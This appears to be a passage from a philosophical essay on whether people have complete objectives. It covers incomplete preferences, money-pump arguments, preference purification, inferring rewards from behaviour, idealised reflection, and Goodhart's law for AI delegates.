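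John Broome attributes hard comparisons to vagueness. "Better career", like "tall", may have clear cases on either side and no exact boundary between them. He imagines the salary in law rising from a few dollars to several million while the design job stays the same. Law starts out worse and ends up better. Suppose there is a range of salaries in between at which it is plainly false that either career is better. That range presumably has no exact upper end, so just above it there should be salaries at which it is unclear whether law is better but still false that design is.

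Broome then relies on his collapsing principle: if it is false that design is better than law, and not false that law is better than design, then law has an advantage over design and so is better. The principle rules out salaries at the edge of the range where the comparison is unclear, so the range would have to end at an exact dollar. Broome finds that implausible and concludes that the whole middle range is vague.

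Critics have proposed counterexamples to the collapsing principle, and a believer in incomparability can reasonably deny that an option with an unclear lead must really be better. But the possibility of vagueness is still a problem for the small-improvement argument. Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, contends that this possibility alone makes the argument fail, because step 3 requires that law with the raise is definitely not better.

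On the usual treatment of vagueness, what is true is what holds on every acceptable way of making the word precise. Each way of making "better" precise produces a complete ranking, just like the admissible completions of the director's preferences. It is then determinate that law is better, worse or equal, since this holds in every ranking, but none of the three is determinate on its own. Completeness would be true in a sense, yet there would be no particular complete ranking for a principal to pass on. (The philosopher Timothy Williamson holds that vague words do have exact boundaries, which nobody can know. On his account, vagueness is a kind of ignorance.)

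### Incomparability and parity

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz accepts the small-improvement argument. On his view, it is false that law is better, false that design is better and false that they are equal, and more knowledge would not change this. He regards such pairs as incomparable. The graduate's reasons don't settle which career to take, so she simply chooses one. If her preferences follow her reasons, she has no complete objective, and neither she nor a delegate can find one by further inquiry.

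Raz uses "incommensurable" and "incomparable" interchangeably, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* notes, while Chang distinguishes them. For her, two things are incommensurable if no common unit measures both. Goodman's example is watching television and falling in love, which have no common unit of enjoyment, although most people would easily choose between them. So the lack of a common unit doesn't by itself create a gap.

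In *The possibility of parity*, Chang (2002) agrees with Raz that in hard cases neither option is better and the two are not equal, but she thinks they are still comparable. She calls this fourth relation parity. Her "chaining argument" for it compares Mozart with Michelangelo as creative artists. It starts with a dreadful sculptor who is clearly less creative than Mozart, then moves through slightly better sculptors until it reaches one as good as Michelangelo. The first sculptor is comparable with Mozart. If no small step can turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, then Michelangelo is comparable with Mozart too. Since Michelangelo is not better than, worse than or equal to Mozart, some fourth relation must hold between them.

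Elson objects that this argument has the form of the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into a non-heap, yet removing every grain leaves no heap. If "comparable with" is vague, a long chain of plausible steps can lead from a true claim to a false one. The objection removes much of the reason for preferring parity to incomparability, though it doesn't show that parity is impossible.

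Chang also thinks a person should choose differently when options are on a par than the other readings would suggest. She says that when options are uncertain, incomparable or vague, nothing in the comparison between them forbids tossing a coin, but that a coin toss is never an appropriate way to choose between options on a par. She bases a proposal for designing AI systems on this difference. Her claim about uncertainty is doubtful, because someone who doesn't know which career is better usually has reason to find out more or to weigh the odds. When options are on a par, she argues, a person can commit herself to one and so create a reason that she did not have before. If the graduate committed herself to being a designer, her commitment would count in favour of design. She would have no complete objective before the commitment but might have a fuller one afterwards, which a delegate who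 had studied her closely the day before could not have discovered.

Martijn Boot defends Raz against Chang, arguing that the small-improvement argument supports incomparability, not a fourth relation of parity. He adds that parity would make a person's choice just as hard to justify, since the difficulty comes from the failure of the three standard relations. On the question of whether a complete objective exists, Boot seems to be right. Both readings leave a gap, because the pair has no place in a single ranking. Goodman infers from parity that an objective function cannot always represent human decision-making. That is correct for a single function, but a set of functions can represent the missing rankings whether the options are on a par or incomparable.

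A person can also prefer one of two options that are on a par. Wlodek Rabinowicz argues that two options are on a par when a reasonable person may prefer either. On his account, law and design could be on a par while the graduate firmly prefers design, and in principle every reasonable person could have complete preferences. A gap in value leaves a gap in someone's objective only if she has not formed a preference between the options.

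### The money pump

Someone could accept that people have gaps and still think it irrational to have them. The best-known argument for this view is the money pump, a series of trades in which a person ends up paying for something she could have kept for nothing.

The director's three plans are enough to build one. Suppose she has adopted the health plan, and a consultant offers to swap it for the education plan for free. She has no preference between the two, so she may accept. The consultant then offers to swap the education plan for the trimmed health plan, which is the original minus a fee. She doesn't rank that pair either, so she may accept again, which would leave her with a worse version of the plan she started with. In symbols, she has gone from A to B and from B to A-minus, although she prefers A to A-minus.

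Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) traces this example to Chang's 1997 work. It differs from the trades that Lichtenstein and Slovic's experimenter used on people who reversed their preferences, because the director has no preference that pushes her into either trade. She could stop after the first trade and keep the education plan, and the consultant would earn nothing. Gustafsson agrees that a scheme for exploiting her is not convincing if she is merely allowed to accept the trades, so he designs a sequence that he thinks she must accept.

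In this version she still starts with the health plan, and the consultant makes up to four offers, stopping as soon as she accepts one. She knows all the offers in advance. The table uses the same illustrative scores as before, and each trim lowers both scores by one point.

| Offer | What she gets if she accepts | u | v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Trimmed health plan | 9 | 3 |
| 2 | Health plan trimmed twice | 8 | 2 |
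| 3 | Education plan | 5 | 9 |
| 4 | Trimmed education plan | 4 | 8 |
| None accepted | Original health plan | 10 | 4 |

Gustafsson works backwards from the fourth and last offer. There the chooser doesn't rank the trimmed education plan against the health plan, so she might choose either. At the third offer, she can take the full education plan or continue. If she continues, she may end up with the trimmed education plan, which is worse, and she can't get anything she prefers to the full one. Precaution therefore requires her to accept the third offer. This means that at the second offer she is choosing between the health plan trimmed twice and the full education plan, and she might take either. So if she declines the first offer, the health plan trimmed once, she may end up with the health plan trimmed twice, which is worse, and she again can't get anything she prefers to what she declined.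 Precaution therefore requires her to accept the first offer. She pays the fee, even though she could have kept the original health plan by declining every offer.

The argument here depends mostly on the precaution rule, which Gustafsson derives from the simpler case. He argues that if the director went from the health plan to the education plan to the trimmed health plan, she acted irrationally, so at least one of her choices must have been irrational. It can't have been the second, because the original health plan was no longer available by then and she did not rank the two plans that remained, so it must have been the first. Whether that choice was rational can't depend on what she actually did later, so it was irrational to give up the health plan even if she would have stopped at the education plan.

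The derivation relies on a principle that Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability, which holds that the rationality of a choice depends only on the options a person can still reach, not on those she has already lost. A further principle holds that if a combination of preferences would force a person into irrationality in even one possible situation, it is irrational in every situation. On these principles, the result applies even if no one ever offers the director this sequence of deals.

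His conclusion is less demanding than it may sound, because he treats a preference as a disposition to rank two options when comparing them. A calculator can similarly add any two numbers without storing the sums. A person who constructs an answer only when asked could therefore have complete preferences. But she would need a procedure that always produces a ranking, and the betting experiments suggest that people have several procedures that can give different rankings.

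### A policy that avoids the pump

Thornley replies that a person with gaps can protect herself with a policy of never choosing an option she ranks below one she has already turned down. In the short version of the pump, the director gives up the health plan for the education plan and must then refuse the trimmed health plan. She keeps the education plan and, by her own ranking, loses nothing.

The policy also blocks the longer sequence of offers, which Gustafsson designed to work on people who take precautions. If the director reaches the fourth offer, she has already turned down the full education plan, so the policy forbids the trimmed one and she will keep the health plan. At the third offer, she can choose either full plan without risk. At the second, she has already turned down the health plan trimmed once, so she can't accept it trimmed twice. Declining the first offer therefore leads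 to either the full health plan, which she prefers to the trimmed one, or the full education plan, which she doesn't rank against the trimmed health plan. She has no reason to pay the consultant, and under Gustafsson's own precaution rule she should now decline.

Thornley also argues that the policy never requires anyone to choose against her preferences, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows the offers in advance, and she plans ahead. Suppose she turns down A and then faces a choice between B and C. The policy could force her to choose against her preferences only if it excluded B for being worse than A and left her with C, which is worse than B. By transitivity, C would then also be worse than A. Both later options would be worse than A, so if she had planned ahead, she would not have turned A down.

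Sami Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proves more general results for a related rule. A person considers the plans that are acceptable to her now and chooses one that no other such plan beat at an earlier stage. The rule protects her both from trades she would be forced into and from those she would only be allowed to make. It also works when chance affects what happens, as long as she reasons backwards from her later choices. Petersen doesn't assume full transitivity, only that her preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference. He developed the rule to support Thornley's proposal for AI systems that would not resist being shut down, but the proofs don't assume that the chooser is a machine.

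The drawback is that her choices now depend on her history. Suppose two directors with identical preferences are each choosing between the education plan and the trimmed health plan. One has already turned down the full health plan and must choose education, while the other never had that option and may choose either. This conflicts with decision-tree separability, which is why Gustafsson rejects a similar approach. He argues that if a director doesn't prefer sticking to her plan, it is hard to see what would be irrational about abandoning it, since the health plan she gave up is a sunk cost.

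This objection is weaker than the usual one against sunk costs. A person who sits through a bad film because she paid for the ticket lets the past override what she now prefers. The director uses her history only to choose between options that her preferences leave open, so she gives up nothing she wants more.

The director also doesn't need to show that breaking the policy would be irrational. Gustafsson accepts that his precaution rule applies even to someone who is certain how she will choose later, because his argument for the rule doesn't depend on what she believes. This seems to me the weakest part of his case. Precaution makes sense as protection against something that might happen, and a director who knows she will refuse the trimmed plan faces no such risk.

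### Whether the policy fills the gaps

A more serious worry is that following such a policy for long enough amounts to having complete preferences. After turning down the health plan, the director will always choose education over the trimmed plan, just as she would if she preferred education. After many choices, her past refusals might determine which option she picks in every comparison.

Chance strengthens the worry. Suppose a coin toss will decide which of two budget changes someone offers her. One adds four points to u and subtracts one from v, and the other does the reverse. Once either offer arrives, she has no preference between accepting and declining it. But a plan to accept whichever comes gains an average of 1.5 points on both functions over a plan to decline both, so before the toss she prefers to accept. Thornley's policy doesn't help, because she has turned nothing down yet.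 She has to compare whole plans in advance. With many chance offers of different sizes, the plans that no other plan beats come to resemble those of someone with a fixed rate of exchange between health and education. John Wentworth and David Lorell make a related argument in *Why Not Subagents?*. They think a system with incomplete preferences would agree to such improvements in advance and end up without any substantial gaps.

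Petersen answers that predictable choices are not the same as preferences. He imagines a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up, but both directions were open to it at the start. He also considers a person who doesn't know what choices lie ahead and so can't settle on a whole plan. In the cases he analyses, which involve no chance events, past refusals fill no gaps if no new options appear. If new ones do appear, the number of options that are unranked against each other limits how far the gaps can be filled.

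In the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, one commenter objected that the rule just makes the person fill all the gaps when she picks her plan. This is largely right about the behaviour of someone who can foresee her choices, but it doesn't follow that she had a complete objective. The director could adopt any of a range of rates for trading health against education and avoid loss equally well, and her preferences don't single out one of them. A delegate who watched her afterwards could learn the rate she adopted, but would be wrong to conclude that she had held it all along.

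### Gaps and risk

Gaps also cause difficulties in a single choice under risk, without any trading. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, considers the principle that if someone prefers one lottery to another, she must prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. Complete preferences satisfy this principle, but Lederman proves that if the set of options is rich enough, incomplete preferences cannot satisfy both it and independence, one of the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions.

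The director violates the principle because she prefers the balanced plan to a coin toss between the health and education plans, but not to either plan on its own. She has to accept the violation, change how she deals with risk, or fill in the gaps in her preferences. Lederman develops a theory that changes how she deals with risk and gives up independence. In *Of marbles and matchsticks*, he asks whether a similar puzzle shows that rationality requires complete preferences.

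A related disagreement is about how someone with gaps in her preferences should choose under risk. In one example, a fair coin decides which of two sealed envelopes funds the health plan and which funds the education plan, and someone adds a small bonus to the left one. The left envelope offers the same chances as the right plus a little extra, which seems a good reason to take it. But whichever way the coin lands, the director has no preference between the contents. Francis and Gustafsson (2025) argue in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* that she should take the left envelope. Their opponents think either choice is permissible, since neither can leave her with something she ranks below what the other holds. People with gaps therefore still need a theory of risk, and philosophers haven't agreed on one. That counts somewhat in favour of completeness, but a person with gaps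 may still be reasonable even if a theory of her choices is harder to formulate.

### What coherence arguments can establish

AI researchers often cite "coherence theorems" that supposedly prove that anyone who does not maximise expected utility will choose options that are worse by their own standards. Thornley checked the theorems they usually cite and found that none proves this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem assumes complete preferences and is not about exploitation. The complete class theorem does concern policies that some alternative beats, but it also assumes complete preferences. Gustafsson's argument is more careful, but it is not a theorem, since it depends on principles such as separability that people can reasonably reject.

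Even a sound money-pump argument would show only that gaps in people's preferences expose them to loss. People may well be exposed, so the argument would not show that their preferences are complete. Similarly, some people gave up their preference reversals after Lichtenstein and Slovic's experimenter traded against them. The threat of exploitation gave them a reason to change their preferences, but it is not evidence of what they had preferred before.

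The claim that people ought to have complete preferences is harder to dismiss, but the money pump doesn't establish it if a person can avoid the loss without acting against any preference. Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, point out that gaps are common in everyday life and that the standard theory gives no advice to people who have them, which they take as a reason to revise the theory. The case for completeness is strongest for someone who faces many risky choices, because a fixed rate of exchange is a simple way to keep those choices consistent, and the director might sensibly adopt one for that reason. But any rate that her preferences allow would protect her from the consultant. A delegate who accepted the argument could therefore ask her to choose a rate, but would have no basis for saying which one is hers.

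## Could a complete objective be inferred from a person, or reached by reflection?

Even if the director can't state a complete ranking, she may have one that her mistakes hide. People who take the wrong medicine, for example, usually still want to get well. An observer who corrected for the director's errors, or the director herself with enough time to correct them, might recover a full objective.

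### Preferences without the mistakes

In 1977 the economist John Harsanyi distinguished a person's manifest preferences from her true ones. Her manifest preferences are those she shows in her behaviour, and they may rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. Her true preferences are those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi gives the example of Ron, who has pneumonia and wants medicine B because he wrongly thinks it works best. If he knew the medical facts, he would want medicine A. Nobody can observe such informed preferences directly, and Harsanyi calls them theoretical constructs.

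The example is convincing because Ron has a settled goal and a false belief about how to reach it. But the director could know exactly how many patients the clinics would treat and how many children the schools would teach, and still not rank the two plans. An observer using Harsanyi's definition would look for the preferences she would have with full information, but those preferences may not cover every pair of options.

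Many behavioural economists use a similar idea, which the philosopher Daniel Hausman calls preference purification. They treat inconsistencies in a person's choices as errors and try to reconstruct what she would have chosen without them. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe a medical version by Han Bleichrodt, Jose Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker. A physician has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who once gave inconsistent answers to survey questions about health risks. The physician fits a model to those answers, allowing for a skewed response to probabilities and an extra aversion to losses. He then removes both distortions and chooses the treatment with the highest expected utility. This always yields a complete objective, because the model contains a utility function from the start.

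Infante and colleagues argue that purification relies on an "inner rational agent", a self with coherent preferences inside a shell of faulty psychology. They find nothing in psychology that matches this description. Psychologists often divide thinking into a fast, automatic system and a slower, reflective one. There is little reason to expect the reflective system to have a full set of preferences of its own, because it probably evolved later to support the automatic one.

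It can also be unclear which choice is the error. In one experiment, students who chose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who were given the mug and then considered selling it back valued it at $7.12. The framing seems a poor reason to double the price, but the results don't show whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 is too high. Mistakes are easier to identify where there is an independent standard. For example, if two suppliers sell identical electricity, a household that pays more for the same amount has presumably made a mistake.

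Infante and colleagues test the idea with Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. They imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but perfect information, attention, reasoning and self-control. SuperReasoner knows how each food would affect his health and how much he would enjoy it. Suppose these facts don't settle which food is better overall, and he still feels drawn to whichever is at the front. He could act on that feeling without breaking any rule of sound reasoning, so his choices could depend on the display just as Joe's do. If rationality did require a complete ranking, he would have to invent the missing part, and it would be hard to say that Joe had that part all along.

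Hausman disputed parts of this criticism. In their reply, *On the Econ within*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledged that he does not fully endorse the approach they were criticizing. The two sides are close on completeness. Hausman thinks preferences must be complete to always determine choice, but he doesn't claim that sound reasoning will make them complete.

A later defence, *The Econ within or the Econ above*, drops the inner agent and explains purification through structural rationality, which concerns how well a person's attitudes fit together, not how they arose. This answers the charge of bad psychology. But the director's attitudes could be made to fit together with many different weights on health and education, so coherence would not determine which weights are hers.

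### Behaviour as a planner and a reward

AI researchers meet the same problem in inverse reinforcement learning, where they try to infer a person's goals from her behaviour. Most methods assume that she chooses the best option, or comes close to it with some random error. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an observer could learn about a person's goals without knowing how rational that person is.

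They describe a person with two components. The reward, R, gives a number to every action in every situation. The planner, p, turns a reward into a policy, π, which specifies what she does in each situation. All of her skill, bias and confusion is in the planner. A planner and a reward fit the person if

p(R) = π.

They then assume that the observer already knows π perfectly, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, so watching her for longer would add no information.

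Take someone who picks tea over coffee. At least three descriptions fit.

| Description | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Planner | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She prefers tea and chooses perfectly | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest reward | Tea |
| She prefers coffee and chooses as badly as possible | −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest reward | Tea |
| She has no preference and acts from habit | 0 | 0 | Always takes tea | Tea |

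The second description comes from the first by reversing both components, and the same move works for any person. Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of a planner, −p, as the planner that does with any reward what p would do with the opposite reward, so (−p)(R) = p(−R). It follows that

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π.

The two signs cancel in every situation. If the tea drinker walks an extra mile for tea, then on the reversed description she is going out of her way to get what she likes least. Saying that she loves tea is also behaviour, and on the reversed description she is misreporting her tastes. The third description is even more general, because a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs π is compatible with any reward.

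Some ambiguity in rewards is harmless, such as the choice of zero and unit. If a person always chooses optimally, an observer can resolve many other ambiguities by watching her in more environments. But no number of environments will distinguish a rational tea drinker from her reversed counterpart. An AI system can't solve this problem by hedging between possible rewards either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues which implies that, whatever policy the system follows, its shortfall under some possible reward is at least half the worst possible shortfall.

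### Why simplicity does not help

The reversed tea drinker seems far-fetched, and scientists usually prefer simpler explanations to far-fetched ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. By this measure, the reversed description is almost as simple as the original, because a program needs only a few extra instructions to change the two signs.

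Some of the absurd descriptions are even shorter. Any planner and reward that fit a person generate her policy when the planner is applied to the reward, so no fitting description can be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy itself. The habit description comes close to this minimum because it is the policy plus a reward of zero. Another short description combines a planner that takes the highest immediate reward with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else. Under that description, she is perfectly rational and wanted every blunder she made.

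A sensible description must also specify which choices were mistakes and how large each mistake was, such as how far an irrelevant number raised one student's offer for a keyboard. People disagree about such judgements, and one person may change her mind about them. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore expect sensible descriptions to be longer than the absurd ones. They offer this as a conjecture because "sensible" has no formal definition. They do prove that the absurd descriptions are close to the shortest possible, and that reversing a description barely lengthens it, provided the programming language can express basic operations briefly.

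Other measures of simplicity don't make the inference work. Counting a program's running time as well as its length still ranks the habit description among the simplest. Requiring a simple reward also favours the habit description, while requiring a simple planner favours the one in which every blunder is intended. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex would still allow mixed descriptions, such as one in which the person acts from habit in half of all situations and is perfectly rational in the rest.

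### Assumptions that would help

To narrow down the objectives a person might have, an observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake. The observer can't get these from behaviour alone. People evidently share many of them, since they often agree about what others want and when others have made a mistake.

The most common assumption in AI research is noisy rationality, under which the chance of a person taking an action rises exponentially with its value to them. This rules out the reversed tea drinker, because someone who preferred coffee would usually choose it. But it makes systematic errors look like preferences. A man who overspends every time a shop offers him credit will appear to like being in debt. Researchers can model a particular bias, such as overvaluing immediate rewards, and estimate its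 strength together with the person's goals, but this works only for biases they have thought to include. In a 2023 paper, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate worked out how far people can depart from several standard models of behaviour before those models lead to wrong conclusions about the reward.

Looking inside the person might help. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice holds a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet, though he has been playing with great confidence. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that his hand is better. In this hand the two goals are opposites. An observer who could see whether she was estimating her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner could tell which goal she had. But the observer would still need to know which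 processes in her brain represented the cards and which represented Bob.

None of these assumptions would reveal a gap, because a reward, like any single utility function, ranks all the options. If the director signs the health plan without preferring it to the education plan, a method that assumes noisy rationality will still assign it the higher reward. An observer can detect a gap only with a model that allows for one, such as a planner that uses both u and v and picks arbitrarily where they disagree.

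### From failed inference to a missing objective

Armstrong and Mindermann's result leaves open whether people have a true reward and whether it is complete. A tea drinker may have a definite taste for tea even if no record of her behaviour could establish it. But because any behaviour fits some complete reward, finding one that fits the director is no evidence that she has it.

Charlie Steiner, who writes about how AI systems could learn human values, has a series of posts that restates Goodhart's law without assuming a true objective. In the first post, he claimed that people have no "True Values" inside them. Anyone who infers a person's values has to choose which physical system counts as the person, which circumstances to consider, how to interpret what the system does, how to resolve inconsistencies and how to extend the results to new situations. Different choices give different values,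 and Steiner thought that no one set of choices was privileged.

The reader objected that this ruled out an easy way of finding or defining a good description of someone's values, but not the existence of one. Steiner replied that he was mainly arguing against a naive picture in which humans have a utility function and we judge an AI by comparing its results with that function. He wanted to know how to talk formally about an AI's goals going wrong without such a standard. The reader answered that Steiner still seemed to be calling the picture wrong because it was hard to apply. Steiner agreed that he needed to make his claim clearer.

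The reader was right that the difficulty of inferring an objective doesn't show that there isn't one. But some of the decisions on Steiner's list are more than practical obstacles. If the director chooses the health plan and later puts a higher price on the education plan, an observer needs some fact about her that makes one answer a better guide to her objective than the other. If such a fact exists, she may have a complete objective that the observer has missed, but otherwise she has none and Steiner's conclusion follows. His argument therefore depends on the premise that there is no such fact, which her behaviour alone can't establish.

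Some defenders of a true utility function reply that one must exist, because in principle we could rank every course of action open to a person, take the best and write down a function that it maximises. That is correct if the person's values supply such a ranking, but whether they do is in dispute.

### Completing an objective by reflection

The best candidate for a further fact about the director is what she would conclude if she could reflect properly. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, proposed that a powerful AI should aim at humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". Roughly, this is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were, to the extent that they would then agree. The idea also applies to one person. A delegate could try to predict what the director would decide after far more thought than she will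 ever have time for.

*On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) examines the philosophical view behind such proposals, that what is valuable for a person depends on what an idealised version of her would value. Carlsmith contrasts humans with an imaginary machine whose goal is written in one part of its program. Engineers could make the machine cleverer and better informed without changing that part, and then check that its goal was still the same. Humans have no such part, so their reflection has to produce the objective, and nobody can tell whether the reflection has gone well by checking the result against an objective they already had.

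Full information seems the natural starting point. It would help Ron, and it would help the dog owner in one of Carlsmith's examples, who takes his pet to the park to make it happy without knowing that it is an unconscious robot. But it may not settle conflicts between things a person wants for their own sake. If the director's current knowledge doesn't settle how to rank health and education, more knowledge of the same kind may not either. A person who knew everything would also be very strange. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a galaxy-sized brain, who recommends filling the world with patterns of light that the ordinary Carlsmith cannot understand. He doesn't know whether to trust this being or to regard it as an alien that happens to have started out as him.

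### When the order matters

The result of reflection may depend on the order in which a person considers things. Carlsmith mentions a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who would have called this brainwashing before reading the novel would call it insight afterwards. If reading it early changes how she responds to everything else she reads, then she could end up with different values by reading the same books in a different order.

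Suppose the director starts her reflection by giving a weight of 0.5 to u, the function that favours health. A month in rural clinics moves her weight halfway to 1, and a month in schools moves it halfway to 0. Her weight ends at 0.375 if she visits the clinics first and at 0.625 if she visits the schools first. These numbers are invented, but they show how the same experiences can lead to opposite conclusions when their order changes.

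| Order of visits | Weight after one visit | Weight after both | Top plan | Bottom plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinics, then schools | 0.75 | 0.375 | Education | Trimmed health |
| Schools, then clinics | 0.25 | 0.625 | Health | Education |

In both cases she has seen the same places and learned the same facts, and she need not have made a mistake. If she kept alternating, her weight would approach one third after each month in schools and two thirds after each month in clinics, so her ranking would still depend on when she stopped. The order would stop mattering if she averaged her starting weight with what each visit suggested, because she would end at 0.5 either way. But averaging is itself a way of reflecting, and she would need a reason to adopt it.

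She could use whichever method she now endorses, but she may be as undecided about methods as about plans. Even if she isn't, Carlsmith objects that deferring to that method gives her views about method an authority her other values lack. Someone who wants a colleague to suffer may also want to lose that desire, and we would need an argument that this higher-order desire, or meta-preference, should win. Deferring to the method would also put it beyond criticism, yet if she found that it would destroy something she cherished, she could reasonably conclude that the method was at fault.

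Alternatively, she could use the method that her idealised self would endorse. This is circular, because she needs a method to find out who that self is. Many different methods would also lead to a self who endorsed the method used. The director might be glad of the order in which she saw the schools and the clinics, whichever she saw last.

Stuart Armstrong, who wrote the planner-and-reward paper with Mindermann, has proposed filling the gaps with explicit rules instead. In a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), he described starting with partial preferences, the judgements people make within small mental models. For instance, someone going to a film may prefer to bring a friend, but that preference implies nothing about most of the universe. An AI would collect these partial preferences and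 combine them into one utility function. By default it would add together preferences about the world, and combine preferences about a person's own identity more gently so that none lost too much. The person's meta-preferences could override many of these defaults, but the procedure would always reach an answer.

Armstrong aims for an adequate result rather than an ideal one, partly because people can learn different preferences from the same information in a different order. He distrusts methods that look only for values that approve of themselves, since a person's values could change a great deal before she reached any that did. He also says his approach would have failed if small changes to his rules led to disaster. His plan would give the director a complete objective, but default rules would determine whatever her own preferences and meta-preferences left unsettled. Other, equally reasonable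 defaults could give her a different objective.

### The case for convergence

Those who expect reflection to succeed can reply that path dependence is a sign of too little reflection. A director whose view changes with each visit might notice this, read about order effects and correct for them. The philosopher Michael Smith argued in 1994 that fully rational people would converge in what they want. His evidence was that moral argument tends to produce agreement. Moral argument helped to end disputes, such as those over slavery, that once seemed as hard to resolve as today's. A more cautious proposal is that people should change in small steps, approving each one before they take it.

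This reply is serious because how far people would converge is partly an empirical question, and nobody has observed anyone reflecting for a thousand years. But the evidence for convergence is thin. Agreement that slavery is wrong is not evidence of one correct rate of exchange between clinics and schools. The groups in the unpleasant-sound experiments converged on different prices, though bidding is a much simpler process than reflection. Taking small steps doesn't solve the problem either, because the director could approve every step on both of her routes.

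Even full convergence might not produce a complete objective. Every route of reflection could lead the director to the same firm views about corruption, waste and cruelty, yet leave her without a ranking between health and education. Raz would expect this if the director's reasons really don't settle the choice. Smith's argument makes it more likely that reflection converges, but the views it converges on could still be incomplete.

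The more modest position accepts some divergence and keeps what the different routes of reflection have in common. Carlsmith points out that hardly any plausible idealised version of him would devote its life to eating bricks or torturing cats, so he can treat those as mistakes even if his idealised selves disagree about much else. Similarly, the director might rank the full health plan above the trimmed one under every weight she could reach by reflection. That ranking would then be determinate, but her choice between health and education would still depend on how she reflected.

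Carlsmith concludes that people can't treat their idealised selves as an authority whose verdicts they only have to discover. He uses Chang's distinction between passive and active views of ethics to argue that at some point a person has to decide what to value without a further standard to conform to. If he is right, a delegate that could simulate the director's reflection perfectly might find several versions of her, each well informed and satisfied with its own conclusions. Acting on one version's conclusions would require a choice that she has not yet made.

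## Does Goodhart's law still hold if there is no true objective?

If reflection could leave the director with any of several rankings, it is hard to say when her delegate has failed her. Suppose the delegate raises clinic visits, the proxy she gave it, and she dislikes the result. Goodhart's law would normally explain this, but all four kinds of Goodhart's law assume a true goal, and she may not have a complete one.

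Nostalgebraist's essay "Recursive Goodhart's Law", which Kaj_Sotala (2020), in *nostalgebraist*, put up for discussion on the forum LessWrong, raised the puzzle. Anyone who explains why Goodhart's law matters has to claim that the results are worse, and so needs a standard to judge them by. But any such standard, examined closely enough, has Goodhart problems of its own. A formal example doesn't avoid this, because if Alice's cautious rule of thumb earns more money than Bob's attempt to calculate the best plan, her caution counts as better only because the example treats money as the one true target.

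In the discussion, Brendan Long objected that the essay confused having no goal with having one that is hard to measure. For example, a charity that promises to reduce the official number of COVID-19 cases could succeed by bribing people not to report them, but a donor would have wanted fewer actual cases, which is a definite goal. Kaj_Sotala answered that fewer cases is probably only a means to something else, such as preventing deaths or helping society, and that anyone who keeps asking what each goal is for is likely to reach one that isn't well defined. Abram Demski read the essay similarly, and thought that people who write down a "true goal" beside a proxy have probably written down two proxies, one better than the other.

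Despite the replies, Long's example still shows that the donor can recognise the bribery as a failure without a full account of what helping society means. If the infections continued and only the reports stopped, hardly anything she could mean by it would improve. A better proxy is enough to expose a worse one when everything further up the chain agrees with the better one.

### Goodhart's law or indecision

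David Manheim, who helped classify the four kinds of Goodhart's law, took a different view in the same discussion. He thought that having an incoherent goal is "just sucking at deciding what you want", and not really a case of Goodhart's law. He imagined a young child in a candy store who has one dollar, wants everything, and will throw a tantrum whatever they buy. The child's desires conflict too much for any measure of a good purchase to be right, so the problem isn't that the child chose the wrong measure.

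In *Building less-flawed metrics*, Manheim (2023) lists several causes of bad metrics, including unsuitable data, imperfect correlation with the goal, and incentives based on correlations that aren't causal. These three presuppose a coherent goal that somebody understands. Goodhart made the same assumption, as did the social scientist Donald Campbell, who noticed that people exploit the measures used to judge them. Manheim therefore treats unknown, incoherent and conflicting goals as a separate cause. If the members of a committee have incompatible aims, there may be no metric that correlates positively with all of them. Schools face a similar difficulty, because people want them to prepare students for jobs, encourage curiosity and produce informed citizens, among other things. Manheim thinks using a metric based on incompatible goals is often worse than doing nothing.

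This diagnosis explains why better measurement can't help the director choose between the health and education plans. However, it groups an unknown goal, which may be complete, with an incoherent one. It also treats a goal as either coherent or not, although the director has firm preferences about some choices and none about others. A school could raise its graduation rate by giving a diploma to everyone who enrolled. That would serve none of the aims on Manheim's list, so the metric would have failed even though nobody had decided how to weigh those aims against each other.

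### Absolute and Relative Goodhart

In *Reducing Goodhart*, Steiner calls the usual version of the law Absolute Goodhart. It compares the values an AI system has inferred with a person's True Values. This makes learning someone's values look almost hopeless, because the target is tiny and missing it is supposed to be disastrous. In Relative Goodhart, there are no True Values, and an observer can compare inferred values only with each other. Arguments about how a proxy diverges from the truth then become arguments about how reasonable models of a person diverge from each other.

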